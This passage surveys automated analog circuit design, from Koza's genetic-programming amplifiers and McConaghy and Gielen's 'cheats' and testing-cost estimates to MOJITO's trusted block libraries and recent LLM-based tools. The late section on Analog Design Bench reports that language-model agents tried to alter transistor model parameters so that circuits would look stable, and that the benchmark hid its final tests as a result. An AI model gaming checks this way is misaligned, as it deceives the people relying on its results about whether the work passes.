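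Testing only the finished amplifier at all 27 corners would have taken 27 seconds of processor time at the same speed. This would have shown whether the amplifiers worked when hot or on a weak supply, as JPL's tests did for its NAND/NOR gate, though it would not have guided evolution toward a robust circuit. Koza and colleagues report no such test for either circuit.

### What the group did next

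The group does not seem to have closed these gaps later. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Lee W Jones* lists only papers on lens systems and an antenna after 2004, along with reviews of earlier results. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for John Koza* lists no later journal article or conference paper devoted to an amplifier. For one of the group's next projects, described in *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming*, Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones evolved designs that matched the function of six patented lens systems.

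Koza's *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010) lists 76 results that he considers competitive with human work. The list includes the 60 dB and 96 dB amplifiers, which were scored on three properties, and an active filter from 2005, but not the 40 dB amplifier, which was scored on sixteen. Koza writes that most of the evolved designs differed from the patented ones whose function they matched, partly because a fitness measure does not generally include everything a human inventor had in mind, consciously or not.

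## Why full testing was too costly, and the turn to trusted building blocks

Koza's group scored its 40 dB amplifiers on sixteen requirements. Testing every candidate at all the corners as well would have taken weeks per run. By 2005, Trent McConaghy, who had suggested the amplifier problem to Koza's group, was working with Georges Gielen at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven. That year, in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, they explained that chip makers needed even more testing. They also reported that no company used genetic programming to design topologies, and that analog engineers would be very surprised to hear anyone call it a success.

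The main reason was the cost of a failed chip. A factory needs a set of masks to pattern the silicon, and a set can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the chip fails, the company has to pay for new masks and reaches the market late. A new topology makes failure more likely because nobody has experience with it.

### Cheats

McConaghy and Gielen call a design a "cheat" if it measures well but proves useless on inspection, for example because nobody could build it. One of their examples is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. An engineer who spots this can limit the transistors' ratio of width to length and run the search again, but each such limit takes time to discover and add.

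Some cheats involve properties the score did not measure, such as the shape of the long, narrow transistors. Others come from simulator error. Human designers deliberately avoid the conditions in which SPICE's transistor models are poor, but nothing steers a search program away from them.

Free topology search offers more ways to cheat the tests than sizing a known circuit does, because it has far more designs to choose from. A program that sizes a textbook amplifier can pick bad values, but it cannot join the two inputs together, leave a transistor's control terminal unconnected, or move an input from a control terminal to a drain. All of these faults appeared in circuits evolved at Heidelberg and JPL.

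### What a human-designed topology brings unasked

Human designers build in protection that the specification may not mention, much of it against manufacturing variation. McConaghy and Gielen put the variation between chips at 10–20%, but the mismatch between similar components on one chip at only 1–2%. Designers therefore try to make performance depend on ratios between similar components on the same chip.

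The common-emitter stage described earlier lacks this protection because its gain is proportional to a single resistor. If the factory makes that resistor 15% too large and the current stays at 1 mA, the gain rises from 193 to 222. In a feedback amplifier with a gain of 10, the gain can instead be set by the ratio of a 100 kΩ resistor to a 10 kΩ one. If both come out 15% too large, the ratio is 115/11.5, which is still 10. A 1% mismatch between them changes the gain by only about 1%.

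Symmetry helps in a similar way, because a change that affects both halves of a differential amplifier equally, such as warming, largely cancels out. Current mirrors copy one precise current around the chip, which is easier than generating several. Negative feedback reduces gain somewhat but improves precision.

The designer also intends each transistor to work in a particular operating region, and knows that the circuit may fail if a transistor leaves its region. The designer knows from experience with earlier chips how to lay out the circuit and which stray capacitances to expect.

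A single simulation with nominal component values does not measure most of this protection. In that simulation, the resistor-dependent stage and the ratio-based amplifier can both hit their gain targets exactly, although only the ratio-based amplifier would do so in production. A program that only sizes components gets the protection from the topology it is given, but a program that invents topologies has to test for it.

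### Fifteen years or 152

Corners can cover temperature and supply voltage, but manufacturing variation is harder to cover. One accurate model that McConaghy and Gielen cite uses eight random variables per transistor. A circuit with 30 transistors would have 240 variables, and testing every combination of high and low values would take 2²⁴⁰ simulations, a number with 73 digits. The practical alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which simulates the circuit with several random sets of values.

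Their cost estimate assumes 8 corners, 10 random samples at each, one minute per simulation and 1,000 machines running at 1 GHz. They describe 100 million designs as typical for a harder problem. Those inputs give

100,000,000 × 8 × 10 × 1 minute / 1,000 = 8,000,000 minutes ≈ 15 years

McConaghy and Gielen give the total as 152 years, which is the result of the same inputs for one billion designs. They may instead have assumed 100 million designs and multiplied the time by ten, since they mention that simulations including a layout's stray components could take ten times as long.

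| Tests for each design | 100 million designs | One billion designs |
|---|---|---|
| One nominal simulation | 69 days | 1.9 years |
| 8 corners | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 8 corners, 10 samples at each | 15 years | 152 years |
| The same, with layout effects | 152 years | 1,521 years |

Even 15 years is far too long for a commercial design, and few companies had 1,000 machines to spare. *Trustworthy Topology Synthesis* (2009) gives 5 to 30 processors as typical for automated sizing in industry. With 30, the same work would take about 500 years.

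Ten samples is also a weak test, as McConaghy and Gielen acknowledge. A design that fails on one chip in five has an 11% chance of passing all ten. If a search draws new samples for every candidate, it will find many designs that passed only by luck.

They did not expect faster computers to solve the problem, which they called "Anti-Mooreware". Smaller transistors make computers faster, but they also bring new physical effects that a simulator must include. Modeling one such effect, noise traveling through the silicon, took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 times the one minute of processor time they had allowed. The argument is weaker for engineers who stay with an older manufacturing process, because their models change little while computers improve.

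### How MOJITO assembles a circuit

McConaghy, Gielen and their colleagues responded by restricting the search. *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2007) introduced MOJITO, a program that builds op-amps only from parts that analog designers already trust. Solido Design Automation's patent application, *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, describes MOJITO in detail.

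The library has three types of block:

- An atomic block is a single component, such as a transistor or a capacitor.
- A compound block is a fixed arrangement of smaller blocks, such as an amplifying stage made from an input pair and a load.
- A flexible block offers several alternatives for the same job, such as different loads, and a parameter selects one of them.

The number of topologies grows quickly because the choices multiply. For example, a small library with two input pairs and three loads can make six one-stage amplifiers. If any of four second stages can follow each of these, there are also 24 two-stage amplifiers, for a total of 30 topologies. MOJITO's first library had about 30 blocks and 3,528 topologies, while earlier collections of trusted circuits had fewer than 100. Adding one more family of amplifiers raised the total to 101,904.

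Recombination also works on whole blocks. The program picks a block in one parent and swaps all its parameters with the other parent's, so a well-adjusted current mirror is likely to survive the exchange.

### Rejecting bad designs before simulating them

Most sizing programs choose transistor widths and lengths. MOJITO instead chooses currents, voltages and lengths, then looks up the widths in a table built from 350,000 simulated operating points. It can therefore check with simple arithmetic whether each transistor is in its intended operating region. Free topology search cannot make this check because its transistors have no assigned roles.

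Every new design must pass three checks before it competes with others. The program adjusts the component values, but not the topology, until the design passes.

| Check | Needs SPICE? | Attempts before a design passes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating regions, by calculation | No | 1,000–3,000 |
| Operating regions, by simulation | Yes | 100–300 |
| Minimum performance | Yes | 300–1,000 |

All three together usually took less than 10 minutes on one machine. Solido Design Automation says the purpose was to preserve variety. In early runs, two-stage amplifiers disappeared within a few generations because they have more values to get right than simple amplifiers. MOJITO also separates designs by age so that new designs do not immediately compete with highly refined ones. SPECS similarly protects new topologies by grouping them into species.

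### Searching with five objectives

With five objectives, almost every design is on the Pareto front. Trefzer's program gave preference to the designs that differed most from the rest, which favors those that are excellent on one or two objectives and terrible on the others.

MOJITO instead ranks the designs on each objective and averages the ranks. In a population of 100, a design that comes first on power and 90th on four other objectives has an average rank of 72. One that comes 30th on all five has an average of 30 and is more likely to survive.

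One run optimized gain, gain-bandwidth product (a measure of speed), power, slew rate and dynamic range, subject to further performance limits. It took 12 hours on 30 processor cores and produced 1,576 designs on the Pareto front. These designs used only 15 of the 3,528 topologies. Solido Design Automation found the small number reassuring, because many designers expect a couple of dozen op-amp topologies to serve most purposes. The company's software also turned the results into a decision tree that leads to one-stage amplifiers for low gain and two-stage amplifiers for high gain, in line with textbook advice.

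Palmers, McConaghy and colleagues (2009) searched the larger library with six objectives. The resulting Pareto front had 17,438 designs spanning 152 topologies, and 59 of the designs outperformed an expert's reference circuit. That is only 0.3% of the front, but a front is meant to include many trade-offs that a particular engineer would not want.

An extended version of MOJITO, called MOJITO-R, added manufacturing variation, the most computationally demanding part of the 2005 estimate. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* describes how it searches with different numbers of manufacturing corners at the same time, so that poor designs can drop out after a few simulations and only the better ones are tested on the full set. Its objectives included yield, the proportion of chips that meet their specification.

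### How far past use can be trusted

In *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011) call MOJITO's results "trustworthy by construction" and say its search is orders of magnitude faster than open-ended searches. That trust is reasonable for behavior built into a block. For example, a differential pair suppresses voltages common to both inputs whether or not anyone scores that behavior, as Trefzer's amplifiers had shown.

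Trusted building blocks do not guarantee stability, which depends on component values, the load and how the stages work together, so phase margin must still be tested. The three-stage follower described earlier consists entirely of ordinary stages and still oscillates. A two-stage amplifier from a trusted library can also oscillate if its compensation capacitor is too small.

A block's record is also limited to the conditions in which engineers have used it. McConaghy and Gielen warned that falling supply voltages would eventually make the cascode, a common stack of two transistors, unusable. Simulation with up-to-date models should catch that failure, but a new manufacturing process could introduce an effect that nobody has modeled yet.

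Relying on trusted building blocks limits novelty. MOJITO can combine known blocks in ways that no engineer has tried, but only for jobs that engineers already know how to do. It could not have produced Thompson's tone discriminator, and producing Koza's square-root circuit would have required someone to write a suitable library first. Solido Design Automation acknowledges this limit.

Two projects tried to recover some novelty. *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2008) allowed changes to trusted structures but tracked them, so a designer could see what was new and judge whether the improvement justified the risk. *Automated Constraint-driven Topology Synthesis for Analog Circuits* (Mitea, Meissner and colleagues) combined basic blocks under general electrical rules, which still permitted unusual circuits. Both give an engineer less to inspect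 than a free search does, but the new parts have no record of past use.

### What recent tools score

Free topology search continued, and some recent programs use much broader tests than those of the 1990s. *SpiceMixer* (Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) evolves netlists, the text files that list a circuit's components and connections. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-SPICEMixer, which adds a language model that proposes a new circuit based on three good ones.

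Azar's *SOA-NSGA* uses evolution only to size two known amplifiers. *AnalogToBi* (2026) trains a model on existing circuits to generate topologies. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (Analog Design Bench Team, 2026) gives 50 design tasks to general-purpose language-model agents, which can edit files and run simulations for hours.

| Tool and task | What counts toward the score | What the researchers checked afterwards | Reported problem |
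|---|---|---|---|
| SpiceMixer, latch | Transient analysis over 16 ns | Transient analysis over 1.6 ms; reading the netlists | One of three circuits with perfect scores missed the longer test |
| SpiceMixer, classifier | Transient analysis on 90 samples | Other samples; noisy inputs | The highest-scoring circuit had unstable outputs |
| LLM-SPICEMixer, classifier | Transient analysis at 17 corners; wiring rules; size | Other samples; noisy inputs | Less accurate across corners than at nominal conditions |
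| SOA-NSGA, amplifier sizing | Area, power and gain from equations; operating-region limits | No SPICE analysis | A competing method returned false solutions |
| AnalogToBi, topologies | Electrical validity, with no simulation | AC and transient analyses of hand-picked circuits | None for the op-amp shown |
| Analog Design Bench, 50 tasks | 11 to 2,083 electrical checks per task | The tests agents could see, and their attempts to evade them | Attempts to alter the transistor models |

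The false solutions in the fourth row came from a fast statistical model used in place of the circuit equations. Azar attributes several designs with areas above 200 µm² to that model's prediction errors. Reinforcement-learning tools can face a similar risk. According to *PowerGenie* (2026), AUTOCIRCUIT-RL gets its rewards from models trained on earlier SPICE results, so a circuit could score well because of an error in those models, even if SPICE is accurate.

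### A latch that had to remember

SpiceMixer's latch raises the same issue as JPL's NAND gate. A static latch holds its bit for as long as it has power, but a dynamic latch stores it as a charge that leaks away. The scoring test gave each state only one nanosecond, so it could not distinguish a static latch from a dynamic one.

Uhlich and colleagues anticipated this and retested the winning circuits for 100,000 times as long. Three of their four runs had produced perfect scores, and two of those three circuits passed the longer test. The third narrowly failed, so its fault may have been a slightly wrong voltage or delay rather than a lost bit.

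They also confirmed from the netlists that the two successful circuits were static latches. This check was useful because even the longer test lasts only 1.6 ms. If that time is divided into 16 states, each lasts 100 µs, and the leakage in the earlier NAND example would change a stored voltage by only 0.1 mV in that time.

### Seventeen corners in one score

The classifier must name the species of an iris from four measurements of its flower. Each measurement becomes an input voltage, and the highest of three outputs gives the answer. Uhlich and colleagues shuffled the samples to avoid order effects, a precaution the Heidelberg results support. The outputs of the circuit with the best training score still decayed or overshot. Another circuit did best on 30 samples held out from evolution, and its outputs were much steadier.

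LLM-SPICEMixer added tests at extremes of transistor speed, supply voltage and temperature. It also turned several lessons from earlier evolved circuits into rules, such as that inputs should connect only to transistor control terminals and that no connection should be left floating.

Breaking a rule lowers the score by 0.05 points, the same as adding 20 transistors. Accuracy makes up half of the score, so a circuit can offset that penalty by classifying another 10% of the samples correctly. JPL's wiring restriction was stricter because it made forbidden connections impossible.

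The score averages the results from all 17 corners. The best circuit classified 93.3% of the test samples correctly under nominal conditions and 85.9% on average across the corners. A circuit with 93.3% accuracy at 14 corners and 51% at the other three would get the same average, though Thompson and Layzell's lowest-score rule would penalize it heavily.

Each run tested 131,072 candidates, so it needed about 2.2 million corner simulations. That is practical for small circuits and simulations that cover less than a few microseconds of circuit time. Uhlich and colleagues tested noisy inputs only after evolution, and suggest including them in the score.

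### Agents with hidden tests

Language-model agents make thorough testing more practical because they try far fewer circuits than evolutionary search does. Six-hour runs on Analog Design Bench produced roughly 50 circuit revisions each. At the 80 minutes per design that McConaghy and Gielen assumed, fully testing 50 designs would take less than three days on one machine.

The benchmark's tests are much broader than most evolutionary scores. For a circuit that converts a 5-bit number to a voltage, they check accuracy at all 32 input values under 11 combinations of manufacturing, supply and temperature conditions, and again with eight sets of mismatched components. With the remaining requirements, the circuit must pass all 2,083 checks. In two-hour runs, success rates ranged from 8% to 78%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest.

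While preparing the tasks, reviewers found agents looking for shortcuts. Some tried to alter the temperature coefficients in the transistor models, which could make a circuit appear stable without improving its design. In response, Analog Design Bench moved the final tests to a separate environment that accepts only the submitted circuit. Agents know every requirement but cannot see the final tests or their results.

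Secrecy can keep an agent from detecting that it has already succeeded. In one run, an amplifier passed after about three hours, but the agent kept editing and submitted a version with too much noise. The team found this pattern in 15 of 990 runs.

The checks also leave out component sizes and chip area unless a task limits them, and the team warns that a pass does not mean a circuit is ready to manufacture. One agent submitted an amplifier with two output transistors, each made of 10,000 parallel copies 4 µm wide, for a total width of 4 cm per transistor. The sizing was extreme, like that of the long, narrow transistors of 2005. The amplifier failed because transistors this large fell outside the transistor model's valid range and the simulator could not find an operating point.

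Known topologies still help. When the team gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro a circuit diagram for each task with the component values removed, its success rate after six hours rose from 59.3% to 78.0%. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10 percentage points after two hours but only 0.7 after six, so for that model the diagrams mostly saved time. Each diagram matched its task exactly, whereas an engineer's library would often contain only a similar circuit.
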